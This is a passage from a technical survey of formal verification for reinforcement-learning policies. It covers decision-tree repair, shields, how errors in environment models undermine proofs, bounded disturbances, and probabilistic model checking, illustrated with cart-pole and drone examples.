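The starting figure of 63.8 steps also does not apply to SYMPOL's cart-pole trees in general, because König and colleagues excluded 13 training runs in which the first check ran out of memory before finding a violation. They also count each remaining tree twice, once with its redundant branches and once without. The 48 runs come from only 12 separately trained trees, and the 60 mountain-car runs come from six.

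The cart-pole repairs reduced the mean return by 73 points, but the median was still 492, so a minority of trees account for most of the loss. König and colleagues suggest that the retraining caused this, because its episodes end at step 200 while the return counts up to 500 steps. A tree that lets the cart drift slowly towards the end of the track can do well for 200 steps and fail later. If so, the retraining improved the trees only over the first 200 steps.

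On the mountain car, repair worked much better and did not reduce the return. Even without counterexamples, the loop produced a complete proof in 46 of 60 runs, so most of the success came from repeated retraining and verification. Using counterexamples added seven proofs and cut the average number of rounds from 2.7 to 2.2 in the pairs where both versions succeeded.

Training on the counterexamples clearly helps, so König and colleagues argue that spurious ones can't be much of a problem. But the flagged regions could be useful for training without containing real failures. A state from which the pole only just recovers is also useful to train on, even if the verifier was wrong to flag it.

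### High return and rare failures

A near-perfect return on the cart-pole does not guarantee that a tree can be proved safe, even though the reward closely matches the safety property, since the policy earns a point for every step until it fails. König and colleagues' verifier could not prove any of their six near-perfect trees safe for 200 steps, although all six had passed the ten-step check.

The "unsafe" verdicts alone do not show that all six trees fail. König and colleagues found actual failures before step 200 in two of them. One is the tree that failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled start states. A test of 1,000 episodes would reveal its fault with probability $1 - (1 - 1.2 \times 10^{-7})^{1000}$, or about 0.012%. A 95% chance of finding it would require about 25 million episodes, which at four seconds each would take more than three years on a real cart-pole.

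Such failures are hard to detect from the average return because they barely change it. Even if every failing episode scored zero, this tree's average return would fall by only 0.00006 points out of 500. Return measures how well a policy does from typical starts, and two trees with the same return can differ greatly in how often they fail.

### Shields as an alternative to repair

An engineer can also leave a faulty policy unchanged and add a *shield*, a component that checks actions while the system runs and blocks or replaces unsafe ones. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two ways to apply a shield during training. The shield can remove unsafe actions before the policy chooses, which requires a training algorithm that accepts a restricted list of actions. Or it can replace an unsafe action after the policy chooses it, which works with any algorithm but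 can distort what the policy learns.

A shield has to act before a failure becomes unavoidable. *Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a bouncing ball that must never come to rest. A player can try to hit the ball every 0.1 seconds, but a hit works only if the ball is at least four metres above the ground. Once the ball no longer reaches four metres, the player can't save it, so the shield has to force a hit before then.

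Their tool, Uppaal Coshy, divides the state space into a grid of cells and begins with all the cells that satisfy the safety property. It removes every cell in which each action could lead outside the remaining cells, and repeats this until nothing changes. If $W$ is the set of cells that are left, the shield allows these actions in cell $C$:

$$\{\, a : \text{every cell that action } a \text{ can reach from } C \text{ is in } W \,\}.$$

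Many neighbouring cells allow the same actions, so the tool stores the finished shield as a decision tree with a set of allowed actions at each leaf.

The tool estimates which cells an action can reach by simulating the action from a regular pattern of points in the cell. This under-approximates the reachable cells because the simulations may miss rare outcomes. A missed outcome can make the shield allow an unsafe action, whereas an over-approximation would make it stricter than necessary. Brorholt and colleagues suggest checking whether the approximation is good enough with statistical tests, though these provide evidence of safety rather than a proof.

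Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, build a shield with a proof. They approximate a neural network with a much simpler program and search for an invariant that the program never leaves. If verification fails, they use the counterexample to look for a better program. To balance a pendulum with angle $\eta$ and angular velocity $\omega$, the program computes the control action

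$$-12.05\,\eta - 5.87\,\omega .$$

The network stays in control as long as its action would keep the next state inside the invariant. Otherwise, the program acts, and the proof guarantees that its action keeps the state inside. In simulations of the pendulum, the program never intervened. Across the experiments, the shield typically added no more than a few percent to the running time.

A verified tree could replace this program. For example, Schilling and colleagues found an invariant for their three-leaf cart-pole tree, and that tree could take over whenever a network's next action would take the system outside the invariant. This would protect only the pole's angle, because the invariant does not cover the cart's position.

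König and colleagues object that shielding only moves the verification problem to the shield, which must itself be provably safe and must stay in place while the policy runs. A repaired and verified tree needs no extra component. But a shield can be easier to verify than the policy, since it has to be safe but doesn't have to perform the task well. Its proof also remains valid when engineers retrain the policy, whereas a repaired tree needs a new proof after every change. This makes a shield attractive for a large network, or for a task like the cart-pole where repair has not yet produced a full proof.

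Zhu and colleagues' shield uses the environment model at every step while the system is running to predict where an action leads. If the model is wrong, the shield can approve an action that causes a failure. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) describes a shield's decisions as safe only within the assumed model.

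## What does a proof say if the model of the environment is wrong?

Every closed-loop proof has a conditional form. If the system behaves as the environment model describes, the property holds:

$$\big(s_0 \in S_0 \;\wedge\; \forall t < n: \, s_{t+1} = f(s_t, \pi(s_t))\big) \;\Rightarrow\; \forall t \leq n: \, s_t \in S_{\text{safe}} .$$

A sound verifier guarantees this implication, but it cannot check whether a real machine follows $f$. If the machine departs from $f$ at even one step, the proof no longer applies, and the machine may be safe or unsafe. König and colleagues list this among the limitations of their method, because a proof is about a policy and a model, so the dynamics have to be known.

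Sometimes there is no model of the environment. Bastani and colleagues had none for Atari Pong, so they could check only the local robustness of their decision tree and could not prove that it never loses.

### Where models depart from machines

**Approximate equations.** The ten-step cart-pole proofs for single trees and for *MoËT* use a linear approximation that replaces $\sin\theta$ with $\theta$. The two differ by about 0.00002 when the pole leans by 0.05 radians. At the 12-degree limit, they differ by 0.0015, or 0.7%. This is one of the smaller errors, and it is easy to calculate.

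Two standard models of the same cart-pole differ by about 0.003 radians in the pole's angle after a single push. In the benchmark's model, the push has no effect on the angle until the following step, but in continuous time it already turns the pole during the first 0.02 seconds. Schilling and colleagues developed their continuous-time method because converting a continuous system to discrete steps weakens the guarantee for the original system.

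The toy Pong proof relies on a minimum vertical speed, which the ball keeps only because the model has no friction. If each bounce took away 1% of the ball's speed, a ball that started at the minimum would fall below it at the first bounce. When the ball returned to the upper half, its state would no longer be one of the start states, so the argument could not be repeated for the next trip.

Schilling and colleagues assume that the policy responds instantly. A small tree takes very little time to evaluate, but sensors and motors add delays. If we ignore gravity, the three-node tree that pushes left if $\omega \leq 0$ and right otherwise makes a pole with a starting angular velocity of 0.05 alternate between 0.05 and −0.243. If every push after the first arrives one step late, the angular velocity ranges from −0.536 to 0.343, a range three times as wide. A proof that leaves out the delay therefore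 doesn't cover the delayed system, but an engineer who knows the delay can add it to the model by storing the last action as an extra state variable.

If Schilling and colleagues' program used the mistaken cart-pole equations printed in their paper, their unlimited proof is valid only for a gentler system than the benchmark.

**Rounding.** Computers round numbers, and near a split a tiny rounding error can reverse the action. A proof in exact arithmetic may therefore not hold for a policy that runs with rounded numbers. König and colleagues saw this effect when they compared their trees with pruned copies that choose the same actions. The verified horizons differed slightly, averaging 64.1 and 63.5 steps, because the rounding depends on how the tree is laid out. Their verifier rounds every bound of a box outwards, so its "safe" verdicts account for rounding errors.

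### How a small error grows

Suppose a model's prediction for one step is never wrong by more than $\delta$, and a gap between two states grows by at most a factor $L$ per step. If $e_t$ is the gap between the true and the modelled state after $t$ steps, then

$$e_{t+1} \leq L\,e_t + \delta .$$

The first term is the old gap after one step of growth, and the second is the new error. Both systems start in the same state, so $e_0 = 0$. Applying the inequality repeatedly gives

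$$e_t \;\leq\; \delta\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{t-1}) \;=\; \delta\,\frac{L^t - 1}{L - 1} .$$

With $\delta = 0.001$ and $L = 1.1$, the bound grows like this:

| Steps | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.016 |
| 30 | 0.16 |
| 50 | 1.2 |
| 200 | 1.9 million |

These values are realistic for the cart-pole. The small-angle model gives $L \approx 1.08$ if both systems receive the same pushes and errors in angular velocity are divided by about 4 to make them comparable with errors in the angle. A push that is 1% too weak changes the angular velocity by 0.003, or about 0.0007 after this scaling.

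A proof that covers only a few steps can allow for such an error by using a stricter limit. If the model's angle stays within 0.1935 radians for ten steps, the true angle stays within 0.2095, because the two differ by at most 0.016. By step 33, the bound on the difference is larger than the limit, so a stricter limit can't help a proof that covers 200 steps.

The value of $L$ matters more than the value of $\delta$. If $L$ is below 1, so that differences shrink over time, the gap never exceeds $\delta/(1-L)$. With $L = 0.9$ and $\delta = 0.001$, that limit is 0.01.

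### Why the bound fails at a split

The calculation above assumed the same pushes in both systems. But the policy chooses each push based on the state, so $L$ has to describe the whole closed loop, including the tree. For a tree with fixed actions at its leaves, usually no such $L$ exists.

Suppose that, for the same three-node tree, the modelled angular velocity is 0.0005 and the true one is −0.0005, with the pole upright in both cases. The tree pushes right in the model and left in reality. One step later, the angular velocities are about −0.2925 and 0.2925, so the gap has grown from 0.001 to 0.585, and $L$ would have to be at least 585. If the two states were only 0.000001 apart, $L$ would have to be about 586,000. Since two states on either side of a split can be arbitrarily close, no finite $L$ is large enough.

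The bound still holds for a trajectory that stays far enough from the splits. If the robustness radius at every modelled state is larger than the gap between the modelled and true states at that step, the tree chooses the same action for both, and only the system's motion widens the gap. But a safety proof has to cover every start state, and the three-leaf cart-pole tree has a split at $\theta = -0.014$, which runs through the middle of the benchmark's start box. For start states close enough to that split, a tiny measurement error can change the first push.

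The two trajectories may both be safe even though they are far apart. A pole that swings slightly left and one that swings slightly right can both stay upright. A verifier therefore needs to show that every trajectory the real system might follow is safe, not that the real system stays close to the model.

### Allowing for a bounded disturbance

The usual remedy is to add an unknown disturbance $w_t$ to the model and assume only that it lies in a known set $W$:

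$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, \pi(s_t)) + w_t, \qquad w_t \in W .$$

The proof must hold for every sequence of disturbances in $W$, so it covers any real system whose one-step error always stays within $W$, whatever the cause. *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the continuous-time version, in which the disturbance can change at any moment and the reachable set contains every state that permitted disturbances can produce.

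For a tree with leaf regions $R_i$ and actions $a_i$, a verifier that follows sets of states needs only one change. After each step, it enlarges the new set by $W$:

$$\mathcal{R}_{t+1} = \bigcup_i \big( f(\mathcal{R}_t \cap R_i, \, a_i) \oplus W \big).$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means that every element of $W$ is added to every state. For a box, this just moves each side outwards.

Suppose the cart-pole's motor can be up to 10% too strong or too weak. One push changes the angular velocity by about 0.293, so the error is at most about 0.03. Take the start states where the three-leaf tree pushes right, with $\theta$ above −0.014 and up to 0.05, and $\omega$ between −0.05 and 0.05. The benchmark's step-by-step model, with small angles, gives these ranges:

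| | Exact model | Error of up to 0.03 in $\omega$ at each step |
|---|---|---|
| $\theta$ after the first step | −0.015 to 0.051 | −0.015 to 0.051 |
| $\omega$ after the first step | −0.347 to −0.227 | −0.377 to −0.197 |
| Second push | left | left, or right in a thin slice |
| $\omega$ after the second step | −0.059 to 0.082 | −0.119 to 0.138 after a left push; −0.528 to −0.444 after a right push |

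Without the disturbance, the second push is always to the left, so the verifier doesn't have to split the set. With the disturbance, the box extends just past the tree's threshold of $\omega = -0.201$, and the verifier has to split the box there. In the slice where $\theta > -0.014$ and $\omega > -0.201$, the tree pushes right a second time. As a result, the angular velocities after two steps span 0.67 instead of 0.14.

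A pole that starts near $\theta = 0.05$ and $\omega = 0.05$, with a push that is 10% too weak, does end up in the slice, so the slice is not a false alarm. The second push to the right is harmless, because the pole is still leaning right and the push swings it back towards upright. But the verifier has to track the slice as an extra piece from then on.

This method avoids the exponential growth of the earlier bound if the policy corrects errors faster than they arise. For example, suppose a closed loop halves its state at every step and the disturbance is at most 0.01:

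$$s_{t+1} = 0.5\,s_t + w_t .$$

If $s_t$ is between −0.02 and 0.02, the next state is again between −0.02 and 0.02, so a system that starts in this range never leaves it. In general, the condition for an invariant $I$ becomes

$$F(I) \oplus W \subseteq I ,$$

where $F(I)$ is again the set of states one step later. The policy has to return every state to $I$ with enough room to spare for the largest disturbance.

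A similar idea can remove the error from a linear approximation. Bastani and colleagues suggest enclosing the true motion between an upper and a lower piecewise-linear function. The solver would then consider every next state between the two, and the proof would apply to the original equations.

### What the disturbance costs

The enlarged sets cross more splits, so the verifier has to follow more pieces. They also make an "unsafe" verdict less informative, because the violation may occur only under a disturbance that never happens in practice.

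*A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (2019) measured how much precision is lost on the mountain car, with a neural network as the policy. Its method proved that the car reaches the goal for disturbances up to 0.25. In simulations where the disturbance always opposed the car's acceleration, the car reached the goal for all disturbances below 0.5. The proof covers about half of the range that appeared safe in simulation. The method may be too imprecise to prove that the rest is safe, or the rest may contain rare failures that the simulations missed.

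The paper also reports tests with random disturbances, drawn anew at each step from a range centred on zero. These had no effect on average because they cancelled out. A policy can therefore do well in tests with random noise and still fail under a steady error of the same size, such as a motor that is always too weak or a track that slopes slightly.

A disturbance set is also a poor way to cover a large known error. In the gentler cart-pole equations that Schilling and colleagues print, a push changes the angular velocity by about 0.16, compared with 0.29 in the benchmark. To cover the benchmark, $W$ would have to allow errors of at least 0.13 per step. The proof would then have to hold even if the disturbance cancelled four fifths of every push, so a policy that works well on the benchmark could fail the check. It is better to correct the equations and use the disturbance set for what remains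 unknown.

### When the policy does not know the exact state

The disturbance $w_t$ describes errors in the motion. A policy can also choose the wrong action because its sensors measure the state incorrectly. If $s$ is the true state and $E$ is the set of possible measurement errors, the policy computes $\pi(s + e)$ for some $e \in E$.

The verifier should not enlarge the set of true states in this case, because a bad reading does not move the pole. It should instead enlarge the leaf regions, so that both actions are possible near a split. If $E$ is symmetric around zero, the next set is

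$$\mathcal{R}_{t+1} = \bigcup_i \big( f(\mathcal{R}_t \cap (R_i \oplus E), \, a_i) \oplus W \big).$$

For example, if the angle sensor can be wrong by up to 0.002 radians, the three-leaf tree's test at −0.014 can give either result when the true angle is between −0.016 and −0.012.

Velocities are harder to measure than positions. A simple cart-pole might calculate the angular velocity from two angle readings taken 0.02 seconds apart. If each reading can be wrong by 0.001 radians, their difference can be wrong by 0.002, and dividing by 0.02 gives an error of up to 0.1 radians per second. The tree's test at −0.201 is then unreliable for angular velocities between −0.301 and −0.101. The estimate is also slightly out of date, because it is an average over the previous step. A filter that combines many readings can reduce the error, but it has internal state, which the verifier has to include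 in the closed loop.

Checks of a single decision, which Marzari and colleagues call step-wise, can also account for sensor noise and state-estimation errors, but they do not show what happens when small errors recur for hundreds of steps.

Camera images are harder still. Bastani and colleagues avoid them by giving their Pong tree positions and velocities extracted from the screen. They consider this a reasonable limitation for safety-critical systems, since most verification needs a model in terms of such variables anyway. But any guarantee then covers only what happens after the extraction. An image-processing program may usually locate the ball to within a pixel but occasionally mistake another object for it. The proof doesn't apply when this mistake occurs unless the set $E$ includes it, but then $E$ covers much of the screen and almost no policy could pass the check.

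### Where the bound comes from

The proof takes $W$ as given, so someone has to justify it by other means. Some bounds can be calculated, such as a bound on the error of a linear approximation, and others come from a part's specification, such as a motor's tolerance. The rest have to come from measurements.

In *conformance testing*, engineers compare a model with the real system. They run the machine, record each state $s$, action $a$ and next state $s'$, and check that

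$$s' - f(s, a) \in W .$$

Suppose we record a cart-pole for 20 minutes at 50 steps per second, and all 60,000 steps pass this check. If the steps were independent, we could conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about one step in 20,000 breaks the bound, so at most about 1% of 200-step episodes would contain a violation. But successive steps are not independent, so the evidence is weaker than this.

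The recordings also have to cover the conditions in which the policy will run. Data from a pole that stays almost upright do not test the model at ten degrees, and data from a new motor do not show how it behaves after a year. Conformance testing can therefore miss untested conditions, just as testing a policy can, but it tests a simpler claim. It only has to show that single steps stay within the bound, because the proof covers every way those steps can combine.

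The problem is harder when the model is learned from data. *Safety Verification of Model Based Reinforcement Learning Controllers* (2020) considers neural networks trained to predict the next state. The first question it raises is how to find a conservative bound on the model's error, since the true dynamics are unknown. This bound can then be added to the learned model before verification. If the bound comes from the same kind of data as the model, it may be too small in states where the data are sparse.

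A *runtime monitor* can also check the bound while the system is running, by comparing the measured state with the model's prediction at each step. Suppose the pole is upright and still, and the policy pushes right. The model predicts an angular velocity of −0.293, and the bound of 0.03 allows anything from −0.323 to −0.263. If the sensor measures −0.20, either the model's error exceeds the bound or the sensor is wrong. With an imperfect sensor, the monitor has to allow for measurement error, so it can miss small violations.

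A monitor detects a violation only after it happens. This is useful if the machine can switch to a safe fallback, as a wheeled robot can by braking to a stop. A cart-pole has no such option, because the pole falls if the policy stops acting. Its designers would need a second policy with a proof that holds under larger disturbances.

*Online Data-Driven Safety Certification for Systems Subject to Unknown Disturbances* (2023) updates the bound during operation. The method estimates the mean and spread of a normally distributed disturbance, cuts the distribution off at a chosen number of standard deviations, and computes the reachable states over a short horizon. The verdict can therefore adapt to changing conditions, such as stronger wind.

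Its safety theorem assumes that the estimates are accurate at the current time and that the disturbance stays within the cut-off. A normal distribution has no limit, so some values fall outside any cut-off. With a cut-off at three standard deviations, about one value in 370 falls outside, so a disturbance with one component would exceed the cut-off at least once in about 42% of 200-step episodes. A wider cut-off makes this rarer but enlarges the reachable sets.

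### Disturbances in proofs for tree policies

None of the cart-pole proofs for trees or mixtures described so far allows for a disturbance. Schilling and colleagues and König and colleagues both use models in which the state and the action determine what happens next. Their algorithms already follow sets of states, so enlarging each set by $W$ would be a small change to the code. It is less clear whether the proofs would still succeed, because König and colleagues' algorithm already runs out of memory on the cart-pole with an exact model.

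The closest published work appears to be by Schubert and Höller, who verify tree-ensemble policies in environments where an action can have several outcomes. Their models can give one action several rules, each with a condition and a resulting change to the state, and the search follows every rule whose condition is true. For instance, to represent a slippery floor, "move right" could have one rule that moves a robot by one cell and another that moves it by two. The proof then covers every sequence of slips. The rules effectively describe a bounded disturbance, but the method works only for state variables that are whole numbers in a fixed range.

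A tree can also inherit a guarantee of this kind through exact conversion, if the original controller is safe under every disturbance in $W$.

### The dispute over world models

A proof's usefulness therefore depends on whether an adequate model exists, and researchers disagree about how often one does. Bastani and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that the dynamics are available, noting that they are for most real-world robots, including complicated ones such as the walking robot Atlas. König and colleagues expect safety-critical applications to require a proof before a policy is deployed, and they argue that such proofs are feasible for tree policies.

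*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to AI systems in general. Their framework has three parts: a world model that describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification. They state that the proof is relative to the world model. In their view, the main alternatives, such as testing a system for bad behaviour, cannot give strong enough assurance for highly capable AI.

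Andrew Dickson (2024) argues against this programme in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He writes that formal proofs start from complete sets of rules, but physics, chemistry and biology have none that a verifier could use. Even with such rules, collecting accurate enough data about the starting conditions would be very hard. A proof about a symbolic model would therefore give no strong guarantee about the physical world.

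The 2026 survey by Marzari and colleagues also treats the question as unsettled. Most methods assume that the dynamics are known or accurately approximated, but real systems face inaccurate models, disturbances and changing conditions. They ask whether a guarantee should apply to the policy alone, to the closed loop or to a whole set of possible environments, and how to provide the last kind with reasonable resources.

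The two sides mostly have different systems in mind. A cart-pole, a drone or a robot arm follows well-understood mechanics, and engineers can measure how far it departs from its model. For these machines, Dickson's objection shows that a proof needs supporting measurements, but not that it is worthless. A bounded disturbance can cover the remaining error, provided the disturbance is small compared with the policy's own influence.

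In an open environment, nobody knows a bound that is both true and small enough to be useful. Suppose a car driving at 50 kilometres per hour needs about two seconds to brake to a stop. A pedestrian running at three metres per second covers six metres in that time. If the model allows pedestrians to run in any direction at any moment, the car can't be proved safe when someone is standing within six metres of its path, so it would have to slow down on almost every city street. The designers could instead assume that pedestrians look before they step into the road. The proof would then succeed at normal speeds, but it would not apply when someone steps out without looking, and a runtime monitor would detect this only when that person was already in the road.

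## What can be proved when the environment is random and its probabilities are estimated?

A proof that assumes a bounded disturbance treats every event in the disturbance set alike, however rare. When the probability of each event is available, a verifier can instead calculate how likely the policy is to fail. These probabilities are usually estimated from data, so the calculation also has to allow for estimation error.

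### From a policy to a failure probability

In a Markov decision process, the policy $\pi$ determines the action, and the next state is then random. If the policy is fixed, the closed loop moves from state $s$ to $s'$ with probability $P(s, \pi(s), s')$. It is therefore a *Markov chain*, a random process in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. Programs for *probabilistic model checking*, such as PRISM and Storm, calculate the probability that such a chain has a given property.

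Let $x_k(s)$ be the probability of a failure within $k$ steps from state $s$. It equals 1 if $s$ is already a failure. For every other state, $x_0(s) = 0$ and

$$x_{k+1}(s) = \sum_{s'} P(s, \pi(s), s')\, x_k(s').$$

For example, a much simplified model of a pole has only three states: upright, leaning and fallen. Under some fixed policy, an upright pole stays upright with probability 0.99 and starts to lean with probability 0.01. A leaning pole recovers with probability 0.9 and falls with probability 0.1.

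| Steps left | Failure probability from upright | Failure probability from leaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.00199 | 0.1009 |
| 200 | 0.179 | 0.260 |

An upright pole needs at least two steps to fall, and the probability of falling in exactly two is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. The probability that it falls within 200 steps is 17.9%. With no limit on the number of steps, the probability would be 100%, because the pole always has some chance of falling.

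Simulation can only estimate such a number, and it needs millions of episodes to measure a failure probability of one in a million. The model checker computes that probability the same way as any other, to within a small numerical error.

Users usually state the property in probabilistic computation tree logic (*PCTL*). The formula $P_{\leq 0.01}(\lozenge\, \textit{collision})$ means that the probability of a collision ever happening is at most 1%. The reach-avoid formula $P_{\geq 0.99}(\neg \textit{collision} \; U \; \textit{goal})$ means that the probability of reaching the goal without colliding first is at least 99%. Some other logics can describe more complicated sequences of events, but the verifier then has to track progress through the sequence as well as the state. Marzari and colleagues point out that this can make the model exponentially larger.

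The calculation needs a finite list of states, which the cart-pole does not have. Dividing each of its four variables into 100 ranges would give 100 million cells. *Formal Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Bacci, 2021) groups nearby states into regions and calculates an upper bound on the failure probability from each. For neural cart-pole policies, the bound was close to zero for large parts of the start set. In one comparison, Bacci also tried listing every state to three decimal places, which became too slow after six time steps.

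### What the tree contributes

A PRISM model is a short text that lists the state variables and the possible moves. Each move has a *guard*, a condition on the variables that determines when the move is available. A decision tree fits this format because the tests on the path to a leaf form a guard. In the three-leaf cart-pole tree, for example, the leaf that pushes right has the guard "$\theta > -0.014$ and $\omega > -0.201$".

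The policy and environment then form a single readable model, and any program that accepts the model's format can check it. If the failure probability is too high, an engineer can see which leaves lead to the failures.

However, a tree is less essential here than it is for an SMT solver. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) checks neural networks with COOL-MC, a tool that connects policies to Storm. COOL-MC starts in the initial state, gets the network's action, adds the possible next states and repeats this for each of them, so it does not need to analyse the inside of the network. The main limit is the number of reachable states, which a tree does not reduce by itself.

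### A team of drones

Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, applied model checking to decision trees that imitate a team of neural networks. The networks control three, five or seven simulated drones, which move on a 20-by-20 grid and have up to 200 steps to capture three fixed targets. At each step, a drone moves one cell or stays put, and sends one of 128 possible messages to the drones within eight cells. The networks learned by themselves how to use the messages.

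Farooq and Iqbal recorded 100,000 decisions and used CART to fit a tree for each drone. Trees that used the drones' raw observations matched the networks' actions 78.2% of the time. With 50 hand-designed features, such as the distance to the nearest target and the messages received, agreement rose to 97.9% for five drones. Each tree has a depth of 15 and about 1,800 tests, so most people could not read one in full.

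To translate the trees into PRISM, a program rewrites every test in whole numbers. For example, a test for a distance of at most 3.5 cells becomes a test for a squared distance of at most 12. In the model, the drone takes the action given by a leaf with a probability equal to that leaf's accuracy on fresh data, which averages 0.94, and otherwise takes a different action at random.

A model of all the drones together would be too large, so Farooq and Iqbal checked collisions for one pair at a time and added up the results:

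$$\Pr(\text{any collision}) \leq \sum_{i<j} \Pr(\text{drones } i \text{ and } j \text{ collide}).$$

Five drones form ten pairs, and seven form 21. The inequality always holds, but the probabilities on its right-hand side depend on what the other drones do. Farooq and Iqbal replaced those drones with random processes whose probabilities they estimated from 1,000 simulated episodes. The whole check took 52 minutes for five drones and almost four hours for seven.

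With five drones, the model met 16 of the 18 requirements, including all five on safety. The table shows some of these results alongside the networks' results in 10,000 simulated episodes.

| Requirement | Limit | Trees, model checking | Networks, simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any collision | at most 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Any drone leaves the area | at most 5% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| Drones always keep a minimum distance | at least 95% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
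| Two or more drones capture a target together | at least 75% | 82.4% | 86.1% |
| All targets captured in 200 steps | at least 50% | 43.8% | 48.2% |

The other failed requirement was that the drones divide up the roles, which happened with probability 68.8% instead of the required 75%.

These probabilities are averages over random start positions, not bounds that hold from every start. The paper describes the starts as uniformly random, but that does not fit the results. If five drones start in random different cells, at least two are in neighbouring cells about 17% of the time. Those two are already closer than two cells, the paper's example of a minimum distance. Yet the drones reportedly keep their distance in over 97% of episodes. The starts must therefore follow some further rule, and a team that starts closer together could collide more often.

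The collision figure is also not a proven upper bound, because the random processes used to model the other drones may be inaccurate. Farooq and Iqbal put the resulting error at up to 0.08 percentage points per pair, or 1.68 points for all 21 pairs. They write that the total would still be well below the 1% limit, but 1.68 points alone exceeds it. They do not claim that their bounds are provably conservative.

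### How small differences add up

The trees and the networks choose different actions about 2% of the time, so a result for the trees may not hold for the networks. The same problem arises when the policy is exact but the environment's probabilities are slightly wrong, and one calculation covers both cases.

The *total variation distance* between two distributions $p$ and $q$ over the next state is

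$$\frac{1}{2} \sum_{s'} |p(s') - q(s')| .$$

It is the largest difference between the probabilities that $p$ and $q$ give to any event. Suppose two Markov chains start in the same state, and their next-state distributions are never more than $\varepsilon$ apart. We can then simulate them side by side so that, while they are in the same state, they move to the same next state with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$. The probability that they separate at some point in $H$ steps is at most $1 - (1-\varepsilon)^H$. If they never separate, either both fail or neither does. Their failure probabilities therefore satisfy

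$$|\Pr\nolimits_1(\text{failure}) - \Pr\nolimits_2(\text{failure})| \;\leq\; 1 - (1-\varepsilon)^H \;\leq\; H\varepsilon .$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $H = 200$, the bound is 0.2, so a policy with a calculated failure probability of 1% could fail in up to 21% of real episodes. The actual difference can be nearly as large as the bound. If the model assigns failure zero probability but the real system fails with probability 0.001 at each step, about 18% of 200-step episodes end in failure. To keep the possible difference within one percentage point over 200 steps, $\varepsilon$ has to be at most 0.00005.

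This bound grows in proportion to the horizon, whereas the bound for a deterministic model can grow exponentially. A tree's splits do not affect it, because it measures how often the two systems separate, not how far apart they end up. For the same reason, it is useless for small shifts in a deterministic model. If the model puts the cart at 1.000 metres and the real cart is at 1.001, the next states differ, so the total variation distance is 1, its maximum.

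For two policies in the same environment, $\varepsilon$ can be the average rate at which they disagree in the states that one of them visits. Farooq and Iqbal use this version. With a disagreement rate of 0.021 over 200 steps, the bound on the increase in failure probability is 4.2. Probabilities cannot exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing, as they acknowledge. The bound also counts only one tree's mistakes. With five drones, the chance that at least one tree disagrees at a given step can be up to five times as high.

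The evidence that the networks are safe therefore comes from the simulations, where drones using the networks collided in about 0.2% of the episodes. This estimate does not depend on the trees. Model checking would contribute more if the drones used the trees instead of the networks. The 2% disagreement would no longer matter, although the approximations for the other drones would remain.

A policy can violate a requirement even when agreement is high. Gross had large language models write the weights of small networks and then correct them using a list of optimal actions. In one run, the correction raised agreement with the list to 98.4% but made the network violate a safety requirement about fuel reserves. Storm detected the violation, and the language model repaired it after one round of feedback. Kinská and colleagues also check each simplified tree with Storm instead of relying on agreement.

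### Intervals in place of exact probabilities

An *interval Markov decision process* gives each transition a range of probabilities, such as 0.001 to 0.003, instead of a single number. It represents every ordinary Markov decision process whose probabilities lie within these ranges and add up to 1. A guarantee for the interval model holds for all of these processes.

To find the worst case for a fixed policy, a verifier repeats the earlier calculation, but in each state it uses the permitted probabilities that make failure most likely:

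$$x_{k+1}(s) = \max_{p \,\in\, \mathcal{P}(s, \pi(s))} \; \sum_{s'} p(s')\, x_k(s').$$

Here $\mathcal{P}(s, a)$ contains all the distributions that the intervals allow after action $a$ in state $s$. This method is called worst-case or robust *value iteration*. The verifier can easily find the maximum by giving every next state its lowest permitted probability, then assigning the remaining probability to the most dangerous states first, up to their upper limits.

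Suppose an upright pole can move to three states, and earlier rounds of the calculation have already produced the failure probability from each.

| Next state | Failure probability from there | Permitted range | Worst case | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallen | 1 | 0.001 to 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| Leaning | 0.4 | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.019 |
| Upright | 0.1 | 0.90 to 0.98 | 0.917 | 0.98 |

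The lowest permitted values add up to 0.911, which leaves 0.089 to assign. In the worst case, "fallen" gets 0.002 of this, "leaning" gets 0.07, and "upright" gets the remaining 0.017. The failure probability is then

$$0.003 \times 1 + 0.08 \times 0.4 + 0.917 \times 0.1 \approx 0.127 .$$

In the best case, the verifier fills the safest states first and the result is about 0.107.

Narrow intervals can still lead to a wide range over many steps. Suppose a gust of wind knocks the pole over with a probability between 0.001 and 0.003 at each step, and nothing else can go wrong. Over 200 steps, the failure probability is between

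$$1 - 0.999^{200} \approx 18\% \quad \text{and} \quad 1 - 0.997^{200} \approx 45\% .$$

The policy passes if the requirement is a failure probability of at most 50%, and it fails if the limit is 10%. If the limit is 30%, the interval is too wide to tell whether the policy passes, and someone has to collect more data to narrow it.

Farooq and Iqbal suggest using intervals for the drones that they replaced with random processes. They estimate that this would raise the collision bound for five drones from 0.3% to about 0.8%, which is still below the limit, but they have not done the calculation.

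### Learning the intervals from data

The intervals usually come from counting. If a system has taken action $a$ in state $s$ a total of $N$ times and moved to $s'$ in $k$ of them, the estimated probability is $k/N$. *Hoeffding's inequality*, a standard result in statistics, gives the margin of error:

$$\delta = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\gamma)}{2N}} .$$

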